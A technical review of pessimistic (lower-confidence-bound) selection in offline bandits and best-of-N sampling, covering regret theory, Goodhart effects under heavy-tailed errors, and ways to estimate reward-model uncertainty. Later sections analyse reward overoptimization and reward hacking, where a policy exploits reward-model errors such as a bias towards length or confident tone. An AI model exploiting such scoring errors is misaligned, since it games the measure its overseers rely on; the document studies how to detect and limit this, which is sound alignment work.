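Choosing the option with the highest average has no such guarantee. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a problem in which the best option always gives a reward of 1/2 and the others give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Most of the data comes from the best option, but if another option is tested only once and happens to give 1, it has the highest average. They prove that for any dataset size of 500 or more, there is a problem whose C* is at most 1.1 in which this rule's expected regret is close to 0.3.

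That theorem allows a different problem for each dataset size, so it doesn't show that the rule keeps failing on one problem as data accumulates. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets*, construct a single problem on which it does, up to a very large dataset size. The best option always gives a reward of 0.99 and gets half the tests. The others give 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each gets half as many tests as the one before it, except that the last two get equal shares. For any dataset of up to 2ⁿ tests, where n is the number of options, some option gets only one or two tests on average. With probability at least 0.1 it gets exactly one, and half the time that test gives a reward of 1, which is higher than 0.99. The expected regret therefore stays above 0.02 throughout this range, which extends to about a billion tests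 with 30 options. A pessimistic rule's expected regret falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of tests.

Rashidinejad and colleagues show that, when C* is at least 2, no rule can improve on the LCB guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor across all problems with that C*.

When C* is below 2, the best option gets more than half the tests on average, and the simpler rule of choosing the most-tested option and ignoring the results has a much better guarantee. If the best option gets 80% of 100 tests on average, this rule's expected regret is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the LCB theorem with two options and δ = 0.05 only limits the regret to 0.47. But the simpler rule fails completely if the best option gets less than half the tests and another option gets more.

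The LCB rule becomes the highest-average rule as the penalty shrinks to zero and the most-tested rule as the penalty grows. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single penalty setting achieves the best possible rate at both C* = 1.5 and C* = 6. This limitation doesn't apply to *contextual bandits*, where the system chooses an action for each of several kinds of situation. With at least two kinds, the LCB rule is within logarithmic factors of the best possible rate for every C*, without using the value of C*.

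### Where the regret comes from

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, split the regret of any choice into three parts. For the mean-maximising choice among separate options, the split is

t(x*) − t(g) = [μ(g) − t(g)] + [t(x*) − μ(x*)] + [μ(x*) − μ(g)].

The first part is the overestimate of the chosen option, called *spurious correlation* because the choice and the error come from the same data. The second is the underestimate of the best option, called *intrinsic uncertainty*. The third, *optimisation error*, is never positive if the rule picks the option with the highest estimate.

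In the example with 100 options, if the well-tested option averages exactly 0.6, the three parts are 0.5, 0 and −0.4, which add up to the regret of 0.1. If the estimates are unbiased, the second part averages zero, because the data don't affect which option is best. Even then, the first part doesn't average zero, because of the optimiser's curse.

When penalised scores replace mean scores, the first part can't be positive under coverage, because no option's penalised score exceeds its true score. The second part grows, because the penalty also lowers the estimate of the best option, but it is at most 2kσ(x*). The penalty therefore removes an error that depends on the worst-measured options and adds one that depends only on how uncertain the best option's score is.

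Jin and colleagues developed this split for decisions that take several steps, such as treating a patient over a series of visits. Their method works backwards from the last step. In each situation it estimates an action's value as the immediate reward plus the estimated value of what follows, then subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. If the penalties are large enough to cover the errors, the regret is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the path the best policy would take. For ten steps with a penalty of 0.02 each, the bound is 0.4.

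This bound doesn't depend on how much data there is about situations the best policy would never reach or actions it would never take. Jin and colleagues call this an oracle property, because the method does almost as well as if someone had revealed in advance which parts of the data matter. The learned policy can also be better than the one that produced the data. For example, if doctors usually chose a poor treatment but sometimes chose the best one, the bound depends on how often they chose the best one.

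They also prove a lower bound for problems in which the rewards and transitions are linear in a set of known features. For any learning method, there is a problem of this kind in which the average ratio of the regret to the uncertainty along the best path is at least a fixed constant. So no method can make the regret small relative to that uncertainty in every problem. The upper and lower bounds still differ by factors that grow with the number of features and steps.

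Li and colleagues point out that this lower bound covers only one level of difficulty, so it doesn't show how the best achievable regret changes as coverage gets worse. They prove lower bounds over a range of difficulties for one-step problems in which an option's true score is a weighted sum of d known features. In such problems, testing one option also gives information about others. One reasonable measure of uncertainty limits the combined error across all the features, and another limits the error along each coordinate separately. The rule that uses the second measure is the ordinary LCB rule when the options have no features in common. Its worst-case regret is within logarithmic factors of the best possible on every class of problems they consider, whereas the rule that uses the first can need up to d times as many tests. However, this advantage depends on the choice of coordinates for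 the features, and they don't claim that one choice is always best.

### Worst-case regret does not favour the penalty

Xiao and colleagues dispute what the results so far seem to show, that a penalty is the best way to choose from fixed data. They studied rules that choose the option with the highest index, where an option's index is its average plus α/√T(x). A negative α gives the LCB rule, α = 0 gives the highest-average rule, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule that favours uncertain options.

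When the number of tests of each option is fixed, the worst-case expected regret over all possible true scores between 0 and 1 is at most of order √(ln(n/δ)/T_min) for every α between minus and plus the confidence multiplier, where T_min is the number of tests of the least-tested option. No rule can have a worst case below a constant times 1/√T_min. Optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules are therefore all optimal in the worst case, up to a logarithmic factor.

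The simple bounds show why. Write u for the option with the largest μ(x) + kσ(x). Under coverage,

t(x*) ≤ μ(x*) + kσ(x*) ≤ μ(u) + kσ(u) ≤ t(u) + 2kσ(u).

| Rule | Bound on regret | What has to be well measured |
|---|---|---|
| Largest μ + kσ | 2kσ(u) | The option it chooses |
| Largest μ | k(σ(x*) + σ(g)) | The best option and the option it chooses |
| Largest μ − kσ | 2kσ(x*) | The best option |

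Each of these bounds is at most 2k times the largest standard deviation on the list. In the worst case, the best option is the least-tested one, and the LCB bound reaches that maximum too.

Selecting by an upper confidence bound suits a system that can keep testing, because each new test of the chosen option lowers its bound. This correction is unavailable with a fixed dataset, which allows no new tests.

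This doesn't contradict Rashidinejad and colleagues, because the two papers take the worst case over different sets of problems. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems in which the best option gets, on average, at least a 1/C* share of the tests. Xiao and colleagues allow any option to be the best, including one with a single test. The theoretical case for the penalty therefore depends on having reason to think that a good option is among the well-measured ones.

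### When each rule does well

The same two rules can perform very differently on a particular problem. Xiao and colleagues show that the LCB rule does well if the data includes many tests of at least one good option. The optimistic rule does well if all the options worse than some good option have been tested many times, because the data then rules them out. Their bound for the highest-average rule is small only when both the good option and all the worse ones are well tested.

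The first condition is easier to meet. Suppose a random set of m out of n options gets an unlimited number of tests and the rest get one each. The LCB rule's regret bound is then lower than the optimistic rule's with probability at least 1 − 1/C(n, m), where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m options from n. This probability is always at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two options and 0.99 for a hundred. This result assumes that the amount of testing is unrelated to quality. If evaluators give more tests to options they correctly expect to be good, the condition for the LCB rule is even more likely to hold.

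Because this result compares upper bounds, Xiao and colleagues checked the actual regret in simulations. They used 100 options whose true scores rose to 1 in steps of 0.01, and ran each rule 500 times on each dataset. The LCB rule did best when either the best or the tenth-best option received 30% of the tests. The optimistic rule did best when the best option, or the ten best, had very few tests. In a separate set of random problems, the fraction in which the LCB rule did best of the three approached 1 as the number of options increased.

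Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule is close to the best on every problem, even with two options and normally distributed rewards. A rule biased towards the first option does extremely well when that option is better, and its worst-case regret can still be acceptable. For any rule, there are problems where a suitably biased rule has far smaller regret, and the ratio between the two regrets increases without limit as the amount of data grows.

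The ratio exaggerates the practical problem, though. In the pair of problems behind the proof, the true scores differ by at least 0.5. With 100 or more tests of each option, choosing the one with the higher average is wrong less than one time in a million. A biased rule's error rate may be many times lower, but the regret is negligible under both rules.

Xiao and colleagues distinguish the rules by dividing each rule's regret by the difficulty of the problem. They measure difficulty by the error in estimating the best option's true score when it is already known which option is best. For the LCB rule, this ratio is at most a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the total number of tests. For the optimistic and highest-average rules, it can exceed that bound by any factor.

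This gives a precise reason to prefer the LCB rule, but the criterion is close to the rule's own guarantee, since σ(x*) roughly measures how difficult it is to estimate the best option's score. The criterion penalises a large regret only when the best option is well measured. Xiao and colleagues accordingly describe the result as a characterisation of pessimism, which helps when the data is good for predicting the best option's value.

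## Deciding whether a penalty will help

A better guarantee on regret does not always mean a higher true score on average. Suppose the penalty moves the choice from the mean-maximising option g to another option l. Write o(x) = μ(x) − t(x) for the amount by which the mean score overrates an option. The change in true score is then

t(l) − t(g) = [o(g) − o(l)] − [μ(g) − μ(l)].

The second bracket is the mean score that the switch gives up. The switch helps only if g is more overrated than l by more than that amount. Subtracting kσ therefore relies on the more uncertain option also being the more overrated one. Whether this is likely depends on where μ and σ come from.

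### Options with equal uncertainty

If every option has the same σ, the penalties are equal and the choice stays the same. Small differences in σ often don't change it either. By the bound on the cost, the rule can replace g only with an option whose mean is within k(σ(g) − σ_min) of μ(g), where σ_min is the smallest standard deviation on the list. If no other option is that close, the penalty can't change the choice.

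The winner's score is still too high in this case, because of the optimiser's curse, but that affects the forecast and not the choice. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the two for A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users. It compares the winner's estimate with the winner's own true mean and with the true mean of the best version. The first gap minus the second equals the regret, which depends only on which version the company picks. In the basic setting, where both versions have the same known variance, corrected estimates gave less biased forecasts unless the versions differed a lot, but picking the higher uncorrected average did best on regret.

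### Raw estimates and shrinkage

A raw estimate is the measured score before any adjustment for what was plausible beforehand. Suppose true scores come from a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and a measurement y has normal noise with standard deviation s. The posterior mean is then y/(1 + s²), and the posterior standard deviation is s/√(1 + s²).

Option A has a measured score of 2.0 with noise of 1, and option B has a measured score of 1.6 with noise of 0.5. A's expected true score is 2.0/2 = 1.0, and B's is 1.6/1.25 = 1.28, so choosing A for its higher raw score loses 0.28 on average. The LCB rule with k = 1 picks B, because B's bound is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1 and A's is 2.0 − 1 = 1.0. *Shrinkage*, which pulls each noisy estimate towards the prior mean, also picks B, because it compares the expected true scores (the posterior means).

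Raw averages are also the case for which Rashidinejad and colleagues and the textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommend the LCB rule.

The penalty only roughly approximates shrinkage, though. Shrinkage subtracts ys²/(1 + s²) from the measurement, which equals a penalty with k = ys/(1 + s²). This k is 1 for A and 0.64 for B, so no single k matches shrinkage for every option. k is also negative when the measurement is below the prior mean, because shrinkage then raises the score. If A measures −1.0 and B measures −0.8, their posterior means are −0.50 and −0.64. A is now the better choice, since more of its poor result is probably noise, but the LCB rule selects B.

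The penalty therefore helps most when the leading options are well above the prior mean, as they usually are on a long list. The table compares three rules when the true scores come from the same prior. The first row has one option with noise of 1 and one with noise of 0.5. The second row has 50 of each, and its values are approximate.

| Number of options | Highest raw score | Raw score minus one σ | Highest posterior mean |
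|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.443 | 0.426 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

With two options, the penalty slightly lowers the expected true score. With 100, it recovers more than half of what shrinkage would gain.

Shrinkage needs a prior, which an evaluator can sometimes estimate from past results. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) do this for A/B tests at Meta in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, and let the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments. They report less bias and more reliable intervals than existing methods, even when their modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. These results don't show whether the estimates lead to better choices. In an earlier version, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that Bayesian results are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so after selection. If there is no credible prior, penalising the raw estimates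 may be the best option.

### Penalising a posterior mean

If μ is a correct posterior mean, choosing the candidate with the largest μ already minimizes expected regret, so a penalty cannot raise the expected true score and may lower it.

Suppose A measures 2.8 instead of 2.0, while B still measures 1.6. A's posterior mean is 1.4 and its posterior standard deviation is 0.71. B's are 1.28 and 0.45. With k = 1, the lower bound is 0.69 for A and 0.83 for B, so the penalized rule selects B, even though its posterior mean is 0.12 lower. The next table shows what each rule selects as A's measurement rises.

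| A's measurement | A's expected true score (B's is 1.28) | Highest raw score | Raw score minus one σ | Highest posterior mean | Posterior mean minus one σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0 | A | B | B | B |
| 2.4 | 1.2 | A | A | B | B |
| 2.8 | 1.4 | A | A | A | B |

At 2.4 the penalty on the raw score is too small to correct for the noise. At 2.8 the penalty on the posterior mean corrects for noise that shrinkage has already removed.

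Giving up the 0.12 can still be reasonable for someone who wants to avoid bad outcomes. The chance of a true score below zero is 2.4% for A and 0.2% for B. The 10th percentile of the true score is 0.49 for A and 0.71 for B. For normal posteriors, the LCB rule with k = 1.28 picks the option with the highest 10th percentile.

Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, agree that the rule suits this aim, but show that it does not suit someone who wants to avoid a large regret. They measure regret by the level it stays below with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In their example, one option is worth exactly 0, and the others each have a posterior mean of kσ and a standard deviation of σ. The LCB rule gives every option a score of 0, so it may choose the certain one. With k = 2, each of the others has only a 2.3% chance of being worth less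 than 0. Choosing the certain option then gives up 2σ on average and risks a large regret, because one of the rejected options may be much better.

In their simulations, choosing the highest posterior mean beat an existing LCB method, and they found no multiplier that reversed this result. The prior in those simulations was correct by construction. Doubt about the prior is a second reason to penalise a posterior mean. In Xie and colleagues' GSM8K run, for example, the general prior was too optimistic.

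### Errors that σ shows and errors it misses

The penalty works best when bad options have noisy scores and σ reveals this. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse best-of-N for questions with right and wrong answers. Right answers have the higher average score, but the scores of wrong answers may be more spread out. If both sets of scores are normal, the highest of n scores is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above its group's average. The best wrong answer therefore catches up with the best right answer at about

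n* = exp(d² / (2D²)),

where d is the difference between the average scores and D is the difference between the standard deviations. With d = 1 and D = 0.3, this is about 260 samples.

Their standard deviations describe the spread of scores within each group, not the uncertainty of any one score. If all this spread were scoring error, and σ measured it correctly for every answer, subtracting kσ would replace d/D in the formula with d/D + k. A fixed penalty would then delay the crossover but not prevent it. With k = 1, the crossover would move from about 260 samples to about 12,000.

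If the largest errors occur where σ is small, the penalty makes selection worse. Suppose option C has a mean score of 1.0, a σ of 0.3 and a true score of 1.0. Option D has a mean score of 0.9, a σ of 0.05 and a true score of 0.2, because every member of the ensemble overrates its confident tone. Selecting by mean score picks C. The LCB rule with k = 1 scores C at 0.70 and D at 0.85, so it picks D. D's mean score is only 0.1 lower than C's, but its true score is 0.8 lower. Such shared errors are the main reason to test σ before relying on it.

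### Heavy-tailed errors

Even a correct standard deviation gives little information about very large, rare errors. If errors are normal, about one in 3.5 million is more than five standard deviations above zero. If they follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, about one in 600 is that large. The t distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls only slowly as its size increases.

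The difference grows with the number of candidates. One error in a thousand exceeds kσ when k is 3.1 under the normal distribution and 5.9 under the t distribution. For one error in a million, k is 4.8 under the normal and about 60 under the t. A multiplier that is large enough for a thousand candidates can therefore be far too small for a million.

A larger k does not solve the problem if all the options have the same σ, since the rule then still prefers the highest score. With heavy-tailed errors, an extremely high score can be a worse sign than a moderately high one. Suppose half of all answers are right and worth 1, the other half are wrong and worth 0, and the scoring error is independent of which they are. To get the same score, a wrong answer needs an error one unit larger than a right answer does. How much rarer that larger error is depends on the distribution:

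- With normal errors, the extra unit becomes ever less likely as the score rises, so a high enough score almost guarantees a right answer.
- With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, the extra unit is always equally costly. If their scale is 1, it makes the error e ≈ 2.72 times rarer, so the chance that the answer is right levels off at 73%.
- With t-distributed errors with three degrees of freedom, the extra unit eventually makes almost no difference. The chance that the answer is right is 75% at a score of 3, 60% at 10 and 51% at 100.

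*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves this three-way split for true scores within a fixed range. In its simulations with up to 512 samples, the true score rose and then fell under t distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 samples, although the theory predicts an eventual fall. A curve that is still rising therefore doesn't show that more samples would be safe.

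El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) reach similar results for selection in general in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They suggest that selection can become harmful when the true score is bounded and the errors follow a power law, an especially heavy-tailed distribution. This can happen once the fraction selected is smaller than the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the true score's. Even a proxy that has a correlation of 0.99 with the true score might then be unsafe for selecting less than the top 14%. If the true score has a heavier tail than the error, the proxy remains a good guide.

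The same distinction appears in reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that relaxing the penalty can raise the true score without limit if errors are light-tailed. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy score but are no better than the original model. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-N avoids the severe form of this effect for a class of rewards that excludes power laws, because the bound on its proxy score grows only as a power of log N.

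It is less clear how often real reward models have this problem. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of several and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may differ. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were worse than average, and all six were on a programming benchmark. With one of those reward models, the share of correct programs peaked at N = 2 and was 6 percentage points lower by N = 32. With three others, the share started falling with the first extra sample and fell by 8 to 17 points in total.

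The spread of the top scores did not predict where limiting N would help. Predicting this well required answers whose correctness was known. This is evidence against relying on the shape of the scores alone, as *Best-of-Tails* (2026) does when it estimates the tail from the candidates' scores to decide how cautious to be. Gui and colleagues did not have the data to test that method directly.

### Errors that depend on the true score

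Most of the results on heavy tails assume that the error is independent of the true score, which is rarely realistic. For example, if a reward model has learned to favour length, its largest errors fall on long answers that are also bad. El-Mhamdi and Hoang accept that the true score and the error are probably not independent in practice.

Dependence does not always cause harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, consider a true score with variance a and an error with variance b, jointly normal with covariance c. Among options with a proxy score above a high threshold m, the average true score is about

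m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

If the true score varies more than the error, this rises with m whatever their covariance. But in a constructed heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to come with low true scores, and selection drives the true score to its minimum. A lighter tail makes the true score fall faster in that example, so the weight of the tail alone does not determine the risk.

Normally distributed errors can also do harm if their size depends on the true score. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-N then converges on the true score at which the errors are largest. If the worst options have the noisiest scores, the result is worse than choosing at random. An accurate σ would be larger for those options, so a penalty could help.

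El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where a penalty based on standard deviation could not help. At every level of true score, the errors average zero and have the same variance, but their tails are heavier when the true score is lower. Extreme proxy scores therefore come increasingly from very bad options, and the expected true score of the selected options falls without limit. Even if an evaluator knew every error's standard deviation exactly, the LCB rule would subtract the same penalty from every option and so make the same choice as maximising the mean.

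### One choice or many

Trying an uncertain option can be worthwhile if the system will choose again and sees how good each choice was. Suppose option A is worth 0.6 for certain, and B is equally likely to be worth 0.8 or 0.2. For a single choice, A is better by 0.1 on average. If trying B once reveals its value, trying it first loses 0.1 on average in that round, but the system then gains 0.2 in every later round if B is worth 0.8, and can return to A if it isn't. Over T rounds, the expected gain over always choosing A is 0.1(T − 2), or 9.8 for 100 rounds. Neither the LCB rule nor the mean-maximising rule ever tries B.

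Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, compare the LCB rule with choosing the option with the largest upper confidence bound, and study how the better rule changes with the number of rounds, T. The system starts with existing test results and then makes T choices, seeing a noisy reward after each. They measure regret against both the best option and the policy that produced the existing data, which is often the policy already in use.

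For one round with unevenly tested options, the LCB rule has a better guarantee against the existing policy than the optimistic rule does, and the two rules have similar worst-case guarantees against the best option. Over T rounds, the worst-case regret of the LCB rule grows in proportion to T, because it may never try a good option with few tests, while that of the optimistic rule grows only with √T. If all the options start with the same number of tests, the optimistic rule is at least as good for any number of rounds.

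The paper's own method, OTO, switches between the two rules. It keeps an exploration budget, a cautious estimate of how far its total reward exceeds a benchmark set slightly below the LCB choice's initial lower bound. When the budget is positive, OTO takes the option with the largest upper bound. Otherwise it makes the LCB choice, which adds to the budget. Remaining rounds also count towards the budget, so a long horizon allows more early exploration. On each of the two measures of regret, OTO's guarantee is close to that of the better rule.

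When someone makes many choices without feedback, exploring has no value, but good and bad luck tend to cancel. Take 100 independent choices like the earlier one between A, with a posterior mean of 1.4, and B, with 1.28. Always taking A gives an expected total of 140 and a 10th percentile of about 131, while always taking B gives 128 and about 122. Someone who would choose B in a single choice to avoid a bad outcome no longer has that reason here, provided the errors are independent.

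### A checklist

1. If the system will choose again and see how good each choice was, use a rule that explores. Keep the penalty for final choices and short horizons.
2. For a final choice, compare the lead of the highest-scoring option with k(σ(g) − σ_min). If the lead is larger, the penalty can't change the choice.
3. If μ is a raw estimate and there is a credible prior, shrink the estimates and choose the highest posterior mean. Without such a prior, consider penalising the raw estimates.
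4. If μ is already a posterior mean, add a penalty only to avoid bad outcomes or because the prior may be wrong.
5. On a sample of options with known true scores, check that a larger σ goes with larger overestimates. If it doesn't, don't use that σ for a penalty.
6. In the same sample, look at the true scores of the options with the highest proxy scores. If they fall near the top, consider fewer candidates, because a penalty may not prevent the fall.

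## Estimating the uncertainty and testing the estimate

Whether a larger σ goes with a larger overestimate depends on how the developer estimated σ. Some estimators compare the scores of several reward models, and others compare a new answer with the answers in a single reward model's training data.

### Ensembles

Developers usually build a reward model in two stages. *Pretraining* fits a language model to a large body of text, and *fine-tuning* then trains it on preferences to output a score. The members of an ensemble can differ in fine-tuning alone or in both stages.

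In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built the kind of ensemble that needs less compute, in which every member starts as a copy of one pretrained model. They gave each copy a new random final layer and fine-tuned it on a different random half of the comparisons. The spread of the copies' scores measures how much the score depends on those random choices, but doesn't show errors that every copy inherits from pretraining. Five copies need about five times as much fine-tuning, memory and scoring as one.

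Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also built ensembles by pretraining each member separately, from different random starting values and on a different sample of text. The spread of such an ensemble includes variation from pretraining, but pretraining a large model five times is very expensive.

In ensembles trained on preferences, σ also depends on constants that the data don't determine. Preference data only compare answers to the same prompt, so a member fits the data equally well if a constant is added to all its scores for one prompt. These constants don't affect the ranking by mean score. Suppose one member gives answers A and B scores of 1.0 and 0.8, and another gives them 1.0 and 0.2. Then σ is 0 for A and 0.3 for B. If the second member's scores for this prompt are all 0.6 higher, σ becomes 0.3 for A and 0 for B, although neither member's preferences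 have changed.

Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. Subtracting each member's average score over a prompt's candidates also removes the constants.

*Low-rank adapters* make ensembles smaller by letting the members share one large model and differ only in their adapters. An adapter leaves a pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. Fine-tuning changes only B and A. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, these have about 262,000 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Developers still have to train every adapter and run each one on every answer. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) calls this a potential bottleneck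 during training. The adapters may also end up too similar. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) reports that Zhai and colleagues (2024) made this criticism and added a training term to keep the members different.

### Estimates from one reward model

Yang and colleagues avoid the need for several models by using the *Laplace approximation*. Fine-tuning ends at the weights that fit the preferences best, and the approximation measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move away from them. It describes the plausible weights by a normal distribution around the best ones, which is wide in directions where the fit hardly changes. If Σ is the covariance matrix of that distribution and g is the gradient of an answer's score (how fast the score changes with each weight), then

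σ = √(gᵀΣg).

An answer gets a large σ if its score depends on weights that the preference data leave uncertain. If a model had only one weight, and that weight's plausible values had a standard deviation of 0.1, an answer whose score changed by 1 per unit of weight would have a σ of 0.1, and an answer whose score changed by 5 would have a σ of 0.5. Yang and colleagues apply the method only to the adapter weights. It requires a curvature calculation after training and a gradient for every answer. It also covers only models with weights close to the trained model's, whereas the members of an ensemble may have quite different weights.

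Zhang and colleagues need only the last layer. A reward model converts each prompt and answer into a list of d numbers, the features e, and its last layer takes a weighted sum of them to get the score. Zhang and colleagues add up eeᵀ over all the answers in the preference data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, to get a matrix M. Then

σ = b√(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where b is a constant. This has the same form as the Laplace formula, because e is the gradient of the score with respect to the last-layer weights. Suppose there are two features, one common in the training data and one rare, and M is diagonal with entries of 1,000 and 10. An answer with features (1, 0) has a σ of 0.03b, and one with features (0, 1) has a σ of 0.32b. After inverting M once, the developer needs only about d² multiplications per answer and no extra model. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide network, though,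 and it takes the features as given. A good answer and a bad one with the same features get the same σ.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small second network to predict the reward model's internal features. They train it on ordinary answers from the answering model, so they need prompts but no preference labels. They use the network's squared prediction error, which they call *caution*, as the uncertainty, because the network should predict well on familiar answers and badly on unusual ones. Computing caution takes about as long as computing the score.

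A network that fits the features better can be worse at detecting unusual answers, because it may also predict the features of those answers well. On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues' two most accurate networks led to 78–80% correct answers at the largest N, while four simpler networks with about twice the prediction error led to 81–82%. The prediction error also isn't in units of score, so Yu and colleagues rescale the error and the score to unit variance before subtracting the error from the score. The error measures how unfamiliar an answer is, and an answer can be unfamiliar because of its format. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer near the top of 1,000 candidates. The penalty moved it to near the bottom, and they suggest that this was because the answer ignored the required format. A correct answer in an unusual format could be penalized in the same way.

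In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues score pairs of answers instead of single answers, which avoids the problem of arbitrary constants. Their model ends in a Gaussian-process layer, whose uncertainty grows as a pair gets further from the training data. The method needs one model and one pass per pair.

### Rewording and rater disagreement

Another way to get σ from one reward model is to reword an answer several times without changing its meaning, score every version, and take the standard deviation of the scores. If three versions scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the reward model would be responding to something other than content. Using m versions takes m scorings and usually m calls to a language model for the rewording. This method misses errors that the rewording doesn't change. For example, if the reward model favours long answers and all the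 versions are equally long, their scores can agree closely and all be too high.

With human ratings, the σ to penalise is the uncertainty about the average rating, not the raters' disagreement. For m ratings with standard deviation s, this uncertainty is s/√m. Gleave and Irving report that rater disagreement varied a lot between pairs of summaries and was often large enough to obscure the uncertainty due to limited data. Having people rate every candidate in a long list is also too expensive.

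| Estimator | What σ measures | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, different fine-tuning | Sensitivity to random choices in fine-tuning | Several full models to fine-tune and run |
| Ensemble, different pretraining | The same, plus variation from pretraining | Several models to pretrain, fine-tune and run |
| Adapter ensemble | Sensitivity to random choices in adapter training | Several adapters to train and run |
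| Laplace approximation | Posterior uncertainty near one trained model | Curvature once, a gradient per answer |
| Last-layer features | Distance from the training data's features | One matrix inverse, d² multiplications per answer |
| Caution | How unusual the answer is | One small network to train and run |
| Rewording | Sensitivity to wording | Several rewritten versions per answer |
| Human ratings, s/√m | Uncertainty about the average rating | Several ratings per answer |

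### The part of the error that averaging leaves

An ensemble's spread is useful only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much of the error it reflects. Leaving aside the constants for each prompt, write the score that member j gives to answer x as

rⱼ(x) = t(x) + eⱼ(x),

where eⱼ(x) is the member's error. Suppose there are J members, each error has mean zero and variance v, and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The variance of the averaged error ē is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

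Var(ē) = v[1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

The squared spread σ²(x) is the average squared difference between the members' scores and their mean. The true score cancels out of these differences, so only the errors matter. For any set of numbers, the average squared difference from the mean equals the average of the squares minus the square of the mean. The expected value of σ² is therefore v − Var(ē), or

E[σ²] = v(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

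The variance of the averaged error and the expected disagreement always add up to v, so a higher correlation raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. The table shows both for five members with v = 1. Its last column divides the standard deviation of the averaged error by a typical value of σ, the square root of the expected disagreement.

| Correlation ρ | Variance of averaged error | Expected disagreement | Actual error relative to σ |
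|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | no limit |

Subtracting one σ therefore allows for two standard deviations of the actual error when the members' errors are independent, but for less than half of one when ρ is 0.8. Adding members hardly helps in the second case, because the variance of the averaged error can't fall below ρv. A thousand members would only reduce it from 0.84v to 0.80v.

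The same result follows from splitting each member's error into a shared part c and a member-specific part uⱼ, all independent of each other. The averaged error then has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J, and the expected disagreement is Var(u)(J − 1)/J. Averaging doesn't reduce the shared part, and the disagreement doesn't depend on it.

The spread of an answer's scores gives only partial information about even the member-specific part of the error. If the errors are normal and have the same v and ρ for every answer, the spread is statistically independent of the answer's averaged error. Some answers will have a larger σ than others by chance, and penalizing them for it is as useless as subtracting random numbers. With five members, the standard deviation of σ² is about 70% of its expected value, so these chance differences are large. In this model, the penalty can help only if some answers have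 noisier scores than others, so that a large spread tends to identify them.

### Why the scores alone can't reveal shared error

A more careful analysis of the scores would not solve the problem. Afrin and Shihab prove this by taking any function h(x) that averages zero over the candidate answers, adding it to the true scores and subtracting it from every member's error:

[t(x) + h(x)] + [eⱼ(x) − h(x)] = t(x) + eⱼ(x).

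Every member's score stays the same, so anything calculated from the scores stays the same too. But the averaged error has changed by h(x).

Suppose all five members give answer A a score of 0.8 and answer B a score of 0.6. These scores could be exactly right, or every member could be overrating A by 0.2 and underrating B by 0.2, in which case B is the better answer. Telling the two cases apart requires either information from outside the ensemble or an assumption about the form of the errors.

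The harm from the remaining error grows with the number of candidates. Afrin and Shihab assume that the tails of the averaged error are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance s². If the system picks the answer with the highest mean score out of N, the expected overestimate of that answer is then at most

√(2s² ln N),

apart from any constant that applies to the whole prompt. The overestimate can't exceed the largest averaged error among the N answers. For any λ > 0, the expected value of that largest error is at most (ln N)/λ + λs²/2, because the exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of all N errors. Choosing λ = √(2 ln N)/s gives the bound.

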